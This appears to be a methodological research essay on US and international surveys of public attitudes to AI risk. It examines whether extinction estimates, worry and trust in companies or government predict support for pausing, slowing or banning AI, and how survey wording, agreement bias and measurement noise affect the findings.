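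Some evidence supports the first explanation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found, in three experiments with 10,800 participants, that people were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than its existential ones. So people weighing AI's benefits against its harms are probably thinking mostly about problems such as misinformation and job losses.

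The evidence for a single general attitude toward AI comes from surveys that ask about many harms at once. In *Study Report*, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about their concern over 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation. He presents these as two separate tests, but the second result nearly follows from the first. With 16 items and an average correlation of 0.48, the main factor should account for about (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variation. The correlations may also be inflated because every question used the same scale, and some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

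Rethink Priorities' later surveys are more telling because respondents rated statements that seemed to conflict. In *Pulse 2024*, one statement stressed severe dangers from AI, and another put ethical problems such as biased algorithms ahead of more speculative harms. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, with a rank correlation of 0.49. (A rank correlation uses the order of people's answers and ignores the distances between them.) Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise in early 2025 and suspected that these answers reflect a "broad tendency to be concerned about multiple AI risks". The public seems to worry about both extinction and present harms, though advocates often argue about which to focus on.

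The 2024 survey also gives a rough idea of how strong the simple correlation between perceived danger and policy views might be. Agreement that AI is dangerous had a moderate rank correlation of −0.34 with agreement that AI development should speed up. Part of that correlation comes from the wording, because the statement about speeding up also played down harms.

The wording of questions about good and harm also matters. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while Elsey and Moss found 48%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. Answers that change this much with the description may depend a good deal on how respondents picture AI at that moment.

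Extinction estimates still predicted support for a pause among people with the same overall view of AI. This counts against the strongest form of the worry account, because asking whether AI will do more good or more harm comes close to asking directly about affect, the sense that something is good or bad. The question about daily worry measures affect less well, since someone can feel dread when an interviewer mentions extinction and never think about it otherwise. How much the result counts against the worry account depends on what else the good-or-harm question measures.

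### What holding the overall verdict constant removes

Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has a strong reason to expect more harm than good. If she takes that into account, her verdict on AI already contains her extinction estimate. Call the estimate *E* and the other harms she expects, minus the benefits, *O*. Suppose that her overall verdict is simply *H* = *E* + *O*, with higher numbers meaning more harm, and that her support for a pause is

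support = *a* × *E* + *c* × *O*

where *a* and *c* are how much each consideration actually counts. Since *O* = *H* − *E*, we can rewrite this as

support = *c* × *H* + (*a* − *c*) × *E*

A regression that includes both *H* and *E* gives the extinction estimate a weight of *a* − *c*, the effect of extinction minus the effect of other harms. If each has an effect of 0.3, that weight is zero, even though extinction estimates affect support as much as other harms do. If extinction has an effect of 0.4 and other harms 0.2, the weight is 0.2, half the true effect of extinction.

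On this reading, Elsey and Moss's results mean that extinction matters more than other harms when people think about a pause. The weak result for the regulator might only mean that extinction matters about as much as other harms there. The calculation overstates the problem if people mostly leave extinction out when they judge AI overall, as Hoes and Gilardi's finding suggests they might. If extinction has only a small weight *w* in that judgment, so that *H* = *w* × *E* + *O*, the regression coefficient on *E* is *a* − *w* × *c*, which is close to *a*.

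An analyst can just as easily make the opposite error and find an effect of extinction estimates where there is none. Suppose people's answers correlate only because of a general dislike of AI, and extinction estimates have no effect on support. Say that dislike correlates at 0.5 with the extinction estimate, 0.8 with the good-or-harm answer, 0.7 with worry and 0.5 with support for a pause. These figures are invented but not extreme. The estimate and support then correlate at 0.25, entirely because of dislike. Holding the good-or-harm answer constant lowers the estimate's standardised coefficient to 0.11, and adding worry lowers it to 0.08. It doesn't reach zero because neither question measures dislike perfectly, so the estimate still carries a little extra information about it. In a sample of 2,444 people, the coefficient's margin of error would be about 0.04, and the analyst would report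 a clear positive association.

People's extinction estimates could have no effect on their support even if the link survives these controls, and could affect it strongly even if the link disappears. Elsey and Moss's finding on the pause fits the belief account, but the worry account could also explain it if the controls are imperfect.

People's overall judgement of AI may also not belong among the predictors. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, lists people's judgement of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks as an outcome, alongside their support for further AI development. If "AI will do more harm than good" is partly another way of saying "we should hold back", then controlling for it removes some of the support that the extinction estimate is meant to predict.

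Researchers could reduce these problems by asking people to set extinction aside, for instance with "If AI does not cause a catastrophe, will it do more good or more harm?" The answer would measure *O* without *E*. They could also publish the model in stages, first with the extinction estimate and demographics, then adding worry, then the overall verdict. If the extinction coefficient hardly changed until the verdict was added, that would suggest that the verdict question, rather than daily worry, overlaps with extinction.

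### Surveys since 2023

Nobody appears to have fitted the same model since. Bullock and colleagues' is the only other known survey with both an extinction question and an individual-level model of support for limits. They averaged that question into their perceived risk index, so extinction has no coefficient of its own. Rethink Priorities ran a second poll in June 2023 that asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 15% (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 2023).

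Other researchers have treated belief in extinction as one sign of a general attitude to AI. The nine-country survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which concerns policy on military AI, has a four-item measure of perceived risk that combines existential threats with unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and the manipulation of voters. The questionnaire in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) includes the statement "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" in a block on attitudes to AI, next to statements about fear, trust, benefit and job losses. Averaging items like these measures attitude more reliably, but it assumes that extinction does not matter separately.

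Some studies of support for regulation leave out extinction. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society, another measure that doesn't separate extinction from other risks. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found that more than 60% of respondents in both Germany and Spain wanted "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research. It tested predictors such as altruism, attitudes to risk and beliefs about AI's economic effects.

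A European study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), comes closer because it covers the fear that AI will become uncontrollable. Among people who thought current rules were not strict enough, 60% were strongly concerned about this, compared with 29% of those who thought the rules appropriate. But this is only a correlation. General unease about AI could explain much of the difference, since people who strongly believed that AI spreads false information also had a 56% chance of fearing that it is uncontrollable.

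Campaigners have instead asked people for their reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the highest-rated reasons for not developing advanced AI concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. That fits the belief account, but the ratings can't show which considerations separate supporters of a pause from opponents. Both groups might accept that extinction is a good reason for caution and differ over something else.

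Opinion has also changed since April 2023. In Rethink Priorities' survey of about 5,600 Americans in February to April 2025, 56% worried only a little or not at all, down from 72%. With more people higher on the worry scale, worry could explain more of the variation in support for a pause, and extinction estimates could add less than they did. But the estimates probably vary more too, since 63% of Public First's respondents saw at least a moderate risk to humanity in September 2026, so their added predictive power could have risen or fallen.

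## Whether perceived risk predicts support once trust is held constant

Elsey and Moss compared people who were equally worried about AI, but their models did not include trust in AI companies or the government. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in detail but left worry out of their regressions, so their results are mainly evidence about the role of trust.

Their data come from a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a project of the nonprofit Sentience Institute. For the supplement, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. The sample matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They planned the supplement as a one-time survey, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

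### What went into each measure

Bullock and colleagues made each measure by averaging several answers, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliability is their estimate, from 0 to 1, of how consistent a measure's items are with one another.

| Measure | Items averaged | Mean | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk index | AI is likely to cause human extinction; robots/AIs may harm me, people in the USA, future generations | 4.56 | 0.88 |
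| Trust in companies | Trust in companies as a part of AI systems; creators put safety over profits; creators can control all versions of an AI | 3.34 | 0.76 |
| Trust in government | Trust in governments as a part of AI systems; governments have the power to regulate AI; they can enforce the rules effectively | 4.24 | 0.64 |
| Trust in AI | I trust chatbots, large language models, robots, game-playing AI | 3.91 | 0.90 |
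| Support for a slowdown | I support public campaigns to slow AI; I support regulation that slows AI; I oppose such regulation (scored in reverse) | 4.79 | 0.77 |
| Support for bans | I support banning AI smarter than humans, data centres big enough to train it, and sentient AI | 4.71 | 0.79 |

Some of the survey's trust questions allowed only "no", "not sure" and "yes", which the researchers scored as 1, 4 and 7. A respondent who was unsure whether companies put safety first therefore counts as having middling trust in them. IT Brief UK reports that 29% were not sure, while 23% trusted the companies on this point and 49% did not.

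Trust in AI differs from the other two measures because it concerns the technology, while the trust account is about the people who run AI and the people who could restrain them. Someone who says she doesn't trust chatbots may mean roughly that chatbots are risky.

### Three stages

Bullock and colleagues added predictors to their regressions in three stages. The first stage included only demographics, political orientation and how often people came across AI, and it explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans. Older people and women were somewhat more supportive of both. The second stage added the three trust measures, and the third added the perceived risk index. The table gives the standardised coefficients from these last two stages.

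| Predictor | Slowdown, without risk | Slowdown, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk index | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor in both full models. If two people have the same background and the same trust in companies, government and AI, but one scores 1.6 points (one standard deviation) higher on the seven-point risk index, the models predict that this person will score about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and about one point higher on support for bans. The margin of error on each risk coefficient is only about 0.05.

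The model leaves over half of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained parts of the two outcomes are correlated at 0.37. People who want a slowdown more than the model predicts also tend to want bans more than it predicts. Something the model leaves out, such as worry or a general dislike of AI, must be affecting both.

The preprint contains two apparent copying errors. The full slowdown model lists the same coefficient and test statistic for exposure to AI as for trust in government, but in a second run of the model the coefficient for exposure is close to zero. One trust item also has the same mean as another, which doesn't fit the average of its index. Neither error seems to affect the results for risk and trust. In a regression computed from the published correlations alone, without demographics, the coefficient for trust in companies as a predictor of support for a slowdown is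 −0.29 before risk is added and −0.18 after. For bans, it is −0.09 before and 0.05 after. The signs all match the published coefficients, and the sizes are close.

### Does distrust work through perceived risk?

Adding perceived risk to the slowdown model roughly halves the coefficient for trust in companies, and in the model for bans that coefficient disappears. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in the private sector may matter mainly because it affects how risky AI seems. On this reading, people who distrust AI companies conclude that what those companies build is dangerous, and want limits for that reason.

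The arithmetic behind the reading is simple:

total effect of trust = direct effect + (effect of trust on perceived risk × effect of perceived risk on support)

The published correlations imply that trust in companies predicts perceived risk with a coefficient of about −0.24 when the other two trust measures are held constant. Multiplying that by 0.49, the coefficient for perceived risk, gives −0.12. This accounts for nearly all of the change in the coefficient for trust in companies, which shrinks from −0.27 to −0.14 when perceived risk is included. So if distrust comes first, about half of its effect on support for a slowdown runs through perceived risk. The other half comes from people who distrust the companies and want development to slow, though they see no more danger than others do. For bans, distrust has no effect beyond the part that runs through perceived risk.

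But the order could be reversed. People may first come to think that AI is dangerous and then lose trust in the companies building it. Perceived risk has a simple correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown, and 0.49 remains when trust and demographics are held constant. Under this order, the difference of roughly 0.1 would run through lost trust or reflect background differences. Everyone answered only once, so the data fit both orders equally well. They also fit a third possibility, that a dislike of AI makes people both distrust the companies and see AI as dangerous.

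The order in which predictors are added also matters, because any explained variation the groups share is attributed to the group added first. Trust came first and seemed to add 20 points of explained variation for the slowdown and 14 for bans. But perceived risk correlates with the two outcomes at 0.60 and 0.64, so on its own it would explain 36% and 41% of the variation (the squares of those correlations). The full models explain 46%, so trust and demographics together can add at most about 10 and 5 points to what perceived risk already explains.

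| Share of variation explained by | Slowdown | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk only | 18% | 26% |
| Either perceived risk or trust and demographics | 18% | 15% |
| Trust and demographics only | 10% | 5% |
| Neither | 54% | 54% |

The two orders disagree on the shared rows. The pure trust account fits the results poorly whichever order is right. It implies that perceived risk should add little among people with equal trust, but perceived risk adds more than trust does in both cases.

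Distrust of companies may also be too common to separate people well if a pollster asks about it crudely. In the poll that launched the advocacy group AIPI, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. An answer that so many people share can't explain much of why some of them want a ban and others don't.

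### Trust in government

The positive coefficients for trust in government fit the prediction that the strongest supporters of limits distrust companies and trust the government, but the measure of trust in government is mostly about its power to regulate.

Bullock and colleagues checked this by rerunning the models with only the item that asks directly about trust in governments. The trust coefficient fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for the slowdown and from 0.12 to 0.08 for bans. Both are still statistically significant, but in the same models the coefficients for perceived risk were about six times as large for the slowdown (0.51) and eight times as large for bans (0.61). So a good part of what looked like trust was a belief that regulation can work, which also fits the belief account.

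Taken on its own, though, trust in governments with AI goes with lower support for the slowdown (a correlation of −0.28) and for bans (−0.20), because people who trust governments with AI also tend to trust companies (0.68) and AI itself (0.62).

When asked how much they trusted each part of an AI system, Americans gave governments an average of 3.09 on a seven-point scale and companies 3.42. Yet most respondents wanted the government to slow AI down, and Pauketat and colleagues note that people backed government-led regulation despite this low trust. Trust in government therefore can't be why most of the public wants regulation, though it may still help explain why some people want it a little more than others.

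### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any statement, which is a serious worry with these data because all four items in the perceived risk index and all three ban items ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. A person who agreed with everything would score high on both, whatever they thought. The survey's attention check wouldn't have caught them, since it told respondents to choose "Agree".

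One pair of items gives some evidence of the habit of agreeing with statements. Respondents rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". If people were consistent, the two averages would add up to 8, as a 5 on one should mean a 3 on the other. They were 4.90 and 3.40, a total of 8.30, so the average answer leaned towards agreement by about 0.15 points. That is small, but the habit's effect on correlations depends on how much it differs between people, which averages can't show.

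Bullock and colleagues ran a common test for this problem, which checks whether one underlying factor accounts for most of the variation across all their measures. The factor accounted for 37%, below the usual 50% threshold. They call the result suggestive rather than definitive, which is fair because a habit that explained far less than half of all the variation could still inflate one particular correlation.

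The published figures allow a better check. Suppose each person shifts all their agree-disagree answers by their own fixed amount, regardless of their views. The full shift enters the risk index and the ban scale, but only a third of it enters the slowdown scale, because the reversed item cancels one of the other two. If the shift has a standard deviation of half a point, removing it lowers the correlation between perceived risk and support for bans from 0.64 to 0.60. The correlation with support for a slowdown stays at 0.60, because the shift also adds noise to the risk index, which had weakened that correlation about as much as the shift had otherwise raised it.

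*h* also can't be very large. The trust in AI measure, too, consists entirely of agreement items ("I trust chatbots" and so on), so habitual agreers would score high on both trust in AI and perceived risk. But the two correlate at −0.43. If *h* were above about 0.86, their correlation with the habit removed would have to be below −1, which is impossible. Even at that limit, the correlation between perceived risk and support for bans would be 0.50. This way of modelling the habit is crude, but agreement bias can't account for the whole link with support for bans, and it barely affects the link with support for a slowdown.

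The habit of agreeing may well have distorted the comparison between risk and trust, though. Someone who tends to agree with survey statements will say both that she trusts AI and that she wants it banned, which hides some of the true negative link between the two. In a model that predicts support for bans from only perceived risk and trust in AI, the published correlations give coefficients of 0.58 and −0.13. Removing a habit with *h* at half a point changes them to 0.45 and −0.26. Perceived risk is still the stronger predictor, but by much less than the published correlations imply.

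The AIMS data are open, so anyone could estimate the habit directly. Each respondent's "support" and "oppose" answers should add up to about 8, and how far the sums differ from 8 across people gives a rough estimate of *h*.

### A two-sided question in seven countries

Another way to avoid the problem is to measure perceived risk without asking people to agree with a statement. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Their risk question used a scale from opportunity to risk, so a habit of agreeing with statements would not affect the answers. They then used perceived risk, confidence in technology companies, confidence in the national government, knowledge of AI, ideology and demographics to predict agreement that AI requires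 regulation.

People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while neither kind of trust significantly predicted support. This is consistent with the AIMS result on perceived risk but goes further on trust, which seems not to matter.

I would not lean too heavily on that second finding. Respondents answered the risk question two questions before the one on regulation, and the trust questions only after a long experiment, so their risk answers were more likely to match their regulation answers. The risk question also covered benefits, so it may have absorbed some of what trust would otherwise predict, as Elsey and Moss's good-or-harm question may have absorbed part of the extinction estimate. Lundgren and Tallberg entered all the predictors at once, so their results don't show whether distrust predicted support before perceived risk was added. They also measured support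 for regulation in general, which averaged 5.28 out of 7, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI.

In the experiment, each respondent chose between nine pairs of invented proposals, which differed at random in their purpose (safety or innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and in whether the rules would be national or international. People who saw more risk more strongly preferred safety over innovation, but perceived risk made less difference to who they wanted in charge. Trust also affected that choice. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules, while people with more confidence in technology companies preferred them only slightly.

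The trust account predicted a pattern like this, in which support depends on who holds the power. Lundgren and Tallberg had not committed to the comparisons by trust in advance, but the results suggest that perceived risk has more to do with how much protection people want, while trust has more to do with whom they want to provide it.

### How much of the index is about extinction

These results don't show whether extinction estimates predict support, because the extinction item has no separate coefficient. Respondents answered it differently from the other three items in the risk index. It averaged 3.86, the only one of the four below the midpoint of 4, while harm to future generations averaged 5.07. Answers about extinction also varied the most.

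We can't tell from the published figures how much of the link between the four-item index and support for bans comes from any single item. The spread of the items and of their average implies that the items correlate with each other at about 0.66. If we assume that every pair is equally correlated, we can work out two extreme cases that both match the index's observed correlation of 0.64 with support for bans.

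If extinction adds nothing to the other three harms, the average of those three would correlate with support for bans at about 0.65, and including the extinction item would barely change the correlation. If the other harms matter only because people who expect them also expect extinction, the extinction item alone would have to correlate with support at about 0.74. That is hard to believe because a single answer is noisier than an average of four, so personal and national harm probably account for part of the link. Extinction's share of the link could still be anywhere between these extremes, including zero.

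The wording of the item is another limitation. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and one who puts it at zero should both disagree that it is "likely", though on the belief account they may well differ over safety rules. Strength of disagreement may capture some of the difference, but two people with the same percentage in mind could easily choose different points on the scale.

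The question codes that Pauketat and colleagues list put the extinction statement in the same group as five of the six policy statements, and the three other harm statements in another group. If respondents saw the statements grouped that way, the extinction statement had some advantage in predicting policy support, since people tend to answer neighbouring statements alike.

In their own report on the survey, Pauketat and colleagues grouped the same items differently. They put the three other harms into an index of perceived threat and combined extinction with statements about whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI and whether AI safety is among the world's most important issues. Both indices correlated positively with support for bans on sentient AI and on merging humans with machines. But the second index again mixed extinction with other items, one of which is close to a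 policy view, and the regressions used demographics to predict the indices without testing whether the indices predicted support.

The supplement also included YouGov's question on how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and two versions of its question on a six-month pause. So the same 1,099 people gave an extinction estimate as a rating, their level of concern about extinction, their trust in companies and governments, and their view on a pause. Regressing views on a pause on the other three measures would separate perceived extinction risk from trust and, at least partly, from worry. Nobody appears to have published this analysis.

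## Whether a percentage predicts more than a rating or a feeling

The expected-loss rule uses a numerical extinction estimate, but respondents in the surveys by Elsey and Moss and by Bullock and colleagues gave ratings in words. Such ratings can hide differences that matter if the belief account is right, in which case a percentage should predict policy support better than a rating. If the worry account is right, a percentage is only a feeling expressed in an unfamiliar unit, and a pollster would learn more by asking about the feeling.

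### Two surveys that asked for a number

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults how likely, as a percentage, AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), Elsey and Moss adjusted the answers to match the US population and estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% of adults would say exactly 0. A long tail of high answers pulls up the mean, so it would be misleading to say the typical American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction.

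In April, when the options were words, an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". In June, when people gave percentages, only half the public answered below 15%. If people would rank in the same order on both questions, some of those who called extinction "not at all likely" would put it above 15%. The April questions covered different periods, 10 and 50 years, which must account for some of the gap. The rest could mean that the worded scale grouped together people with quite different beliefs, or that asking for a number produced differences that have little to do with belief. Elsey and Moss warn that respondents may not grasp what their percentages imply.

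The same people said how much they worried about AI in daily life and rated a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An estimated 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Elsey and Moss report these results separately, so the published figures are consistent with a gap in agreement of anywhere from zero to 82 points between people above and below the median estimate of extinction risk. The gap would be 82 points if everyone above the median agreed, along with 18% of those below it.

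Even the full data would give an imperfect test, because the statement mentions extinction. Someone who answers 0% has little reason to call the risk a global priority, so the wording alone would create some correlation between the two answers. Elsey and Moss also caution that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies. They kept three other AI questions for private analysis, and one of those may measure policy support better.

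The other survey had a proper policy question. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Respondents rated 18 possible harms from advanced AI, ranging from loss of privacy to human extinction, first on likelihood within the next decade or two and then on impact. The likelihood slider ran from 0 to 100% and started at 0, which may have pulled answers down and makes a deliberate answer of 0 hard to tell from a skipped question.

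Respondents then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were more likely than experts to want a slowdown or a pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated the share giving each answer with a regression that had an intercept and no predictors, which gives only overall percentages with margins of error. It can't show whether people who gave higher extinction percentages were more likely to want a pause.

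They did publish the anonymised data, and nobody appears to have reanalysed them. The 18 likelihoods would allow a sharper test than the link between extinction and a pause alone. If the worry account is right, a high percentage for loss of privacy should predict support for an indefinite pause about as well as a high percentage for extinction. If the belief account is right, extinction should predict it better, because a pause is a drastic way to protect privacy. An analyst could also multiply each person's probability by their own impact rating, as the expected-loss rule requires. Most people presumably rated extinction near the top of the impact scale, but the ratings varied somewhat, since voters' impact ratings for extinction correlated at 0.66 with their ratings for a related catastrophe.

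The order of the questions is a weakness, because respondents had moved 36 sliders about things that could go wrong before they reached the question on pace. That question also asked what to do "about risks from advanced AI". The order and wording probably raised support for caution, but they didn't necessarily change who supported it most.

Percentages like these are also skewed, and an analysis has to account for that. An ordinary regression treats the step from 1% to 5% as equal to the step from 81% to 85%, though on the belief account the lower step is far more likely to move someone past a threshold. In the earlier example of ten people with a 5% threshold, replacing each percentage with its rank, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest, raises the correlation with support from 0.58 to 0.80. An analyst who used the raw numbers could easily, and wrongly, conclude that percentages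 predict less than ratings do.

### The risk if nobody steps in

Neither survey told people what level of regulation to assume. Someone who expects governments to impose strict rules might therefore put the risk of extinction at 5%, but would put it at 30% if she thought nobody would intervene. The survey would record 5%, even though her support for rules depends on the 30% estimate.

Vaccination researchers have the same problem. People who plan to get a flu vaccine can reasonably think they are unlikely to catch flu, so low perceived risk appears to go with vaccination. Reviews in that field recommend asking people about their own risk over a stated period if they do *not* get vaccinated. In *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*, a review of 34 vaccination studies, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) say that the link between perceived risk and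 vaccination often looks weak, and that poor measurement and analysis in some studies have obscured it.

Two later surveys on AI did set a condition. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard University talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents picked one of seven ranges, such as 5–20%, and also rated the CAIS statement.

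Kestin and Soares analyse how the answers moved during the evening, and don't report whether people with higher estimates were more likely to agree with the statement. Agreement couldn't have varied much with the estimates anyway, because 93% of the 89 people who answered both times agreed before the talk. At that point, 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. Even if the 7% who didn't agree all came from the 43% with lower estimates, more than four in five of that group agreed. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the figures can't be taken to represent the public.

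The other conditional question comes from the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's 2025 figures on regulation and a pause. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), half of the 2,000 adults thought it very likely. "Significant harm" covers much more than extinction, but the survey recorded each person's numerical rating and several of their policy views.

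The firm broke both down by score on a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 67% thought harm was very likely, compared with 52% of middle scorers and 30% of low scorers. Yet an immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for low scorers but not for high scorers. The approaches were ranked within each group, so this apparent evidence against the belief account doesn't show which group had more supporters of a pause. Low scorers were also unusually open to unrestricted development (39% supported it), and some of them may have approved of most of the options. Bryson Gillette didn't include a table of pause support by harm rating, which would show whether the two are related.

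### Numbers against feelings in research on flu

Health psychologists have compared numbers with feelings for longer, and they can check both against what people later do. They often distinguish deliberative judgements of risk (reasoned estimates of likelihood) from affective ones (such as worry) and experiential ones (a gut sense of being at risk). In *Risk perceptions*, Weinstein, Kwitel, McCaul and colleagues (2007) found that people's feelings of being at risk predicted flu vaccination better than their judgements of probability did. The strongest predictor they studied was anticipated regret (a correlation of 0.45 with vaccination), which has no obvious counterpart for extinction because nobody would be left to feel regret.

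In *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013) repeated the comparison at a Hong Kong university. In early 2009 they used several question formats to ask students and staff how likely they were to catch flu without a vaccine. A year later they asked who had been vaccinated, and 57 of the 505 people in the analysis had.

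| Measure of perceived risk | Correlation with later vaccination |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or "likely" | 0.13 |
| Six worded options | 0.29 |
| Seven worded options, from "almost zero" to "almost certain" | 0.29 |
| Percentage from 0 to 100 | 0.28 |
| Two agree-disagree items on expecting flu | 0.29 |
| Two agree-disagree items on feeling at risk | 0.31 |

Apart from the crude two-option question, the measures predicted vaccination about equally well. Liao and colleagues still concluded that the seven-option scale was the best measure of probability. In a regression that included both the scale and the percentage, with controls for age, past vaccination and other background factors, the scale's standardised coefficient was 0.28 and the percentage's was 0.16, which was not significant. But the two measures had a correlation of 0.82, so the regression was dividing one effect between two very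 similar measures. With only 57 vaccinated people, chance could easily determine which had the larger coefficient.

The comparison with feelings is more informative because feelings overlapped less with the probability answers. Liao and colleagues combined all four probability questions into one score, which had a coefficient of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for feeling at risk. Both were significant. The authors call feeling at risk the better predictor, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to support a ranking. Each measure still predicted vaccination when the other was held constant, and that matters more for extinction estimates than which one predicted better.

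The published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much each measure adds to the other. Feeling at risk explains 9.6% of the variation in vaccination, and adding the percentage raises this by about 1.5 points. The percentage alone explains 7.8%, and adding feelings raises this by about 3.3 points. Feelings therefore add about twice as much as the percentage, but both additions are small.

Renner and Reuter also argue for measuring feelings. In *Predicting vaccination using numerical and affective risk perceptions*, they argue from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic that worry and a sense of threat predict protective behaviour better than numerical estimates do. In *Risk perception measures' associations with behavior intentions, affect, and cognition*, Dillard, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) compared four measures of perceived risk among people due for colon cancer screening, because the choice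 of measure can change how important perceived risk appears.

These results may not carry over to AI. Most adults have had flu, so they can base a percentage on experience. They have no such experience of extinction, and if they base their estimate on a feeling instead, it will overlap more with worry and add less to a prediction of their support. Getting vaccinated also takes some effort and protects the person who does it, whereas telling a pollster that you support a pause takes almost no effort.

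A fair comparison of percentages and ratings is also harder in an AI poll than in the flu study, where the outcome was whether people got a vaccine. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents rated both the risk from AI and their agreement that it needs regulation from 1 to 7. People who favour the ends or the middle of a scale will do so on both questions, which can strengthen or weaken the correlation for reasons unrelated to AI. A percentage from 0 to 100 doesn't share a format with the policy question, so if a rating predicted support better than a percentage, the reason might be the matching scales.

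### What a percentage adds, and what noise does to it

Suppose that in the earlier invented example, worry correlates with support for a pause at 0.55 instead of 0.50, while the percentage still correlates with support at 0.40 and with worry at 0.60. The percentage's standardised coefficient then falls from 0.16 to 0.11, and worry's rises to 0.48. Adding the percentage to worry explains only about 0.8 percentage points more of the variation in support.

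An addition that small is hard to detect. A survey would need about 700 respondents to have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. Rethink Priorities had 2,407, which is more than enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had 396 voters, which would give about a 55% chance, but weighting them to match the electorate cuts the effective sample to about 141 and the chance to about 25%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask about worry, but the same arithmetic applies to any control that overlaps with the percentage as much as worry does, such as the average of the other 17 likelihoods.

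The example so far assumes that people's answers contain no noise, but someone who says 10% today might say 30% next week without having learned anything. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Noise in an answer multiplies each of its correlations by the square root of its reliability. If the percentage has a reliability of 0.5, the observed 0.40 implies a correlation of 0.40 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.57, between support and people's underlying estimates. The observed 0.60 between the percentage and worry becomes 0.85. With these corrected correlations, the percentage's regression coefficient rises from 0.11 to 0.35, above worry's new coefficient of 0.25.

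So an analyst could find that percentages add almost nothing to worry in a population where the underlying estimate matters more than worry does. But worry questions are noisy too, and correcting for that pushes the other way. The observed correlations are the same in every row of this table:

| Reliability of percentage | Reliability of worry | Corrected coefficient, percentage | Corrected coefficient, worry |
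|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.18 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the corrected correlation between the percentage and worry is 0.95, so the two are nearly the same thing and the regression can barely separate them. The coefficient of −0.18 is more sensibly read as a sign that the correction has broken down than as evidence that, among equally worried people, those who think extinction more likely are less keen on a pause. The conclusion depends so heavily on the two reliabilities that they need to be measured before anyone chooses between the belief and worry accounts.

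Health research has measured the reliability of questions about likelihood, though not the likelihood of extinction. *Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?* used two seven-point questions about the likelihood of infection. One was about the person's own chance, and the other compared it with the chance of others of the same age and sex. Together they had a reliability of 0.61 on one occasion and 0.64 on another. By the standard formula for shortening a scale, a single question would have a reliability of about 0.45. That is probably too low, since the two questions were about different things and some of the difference between a person's answers may be real and not measurement error.

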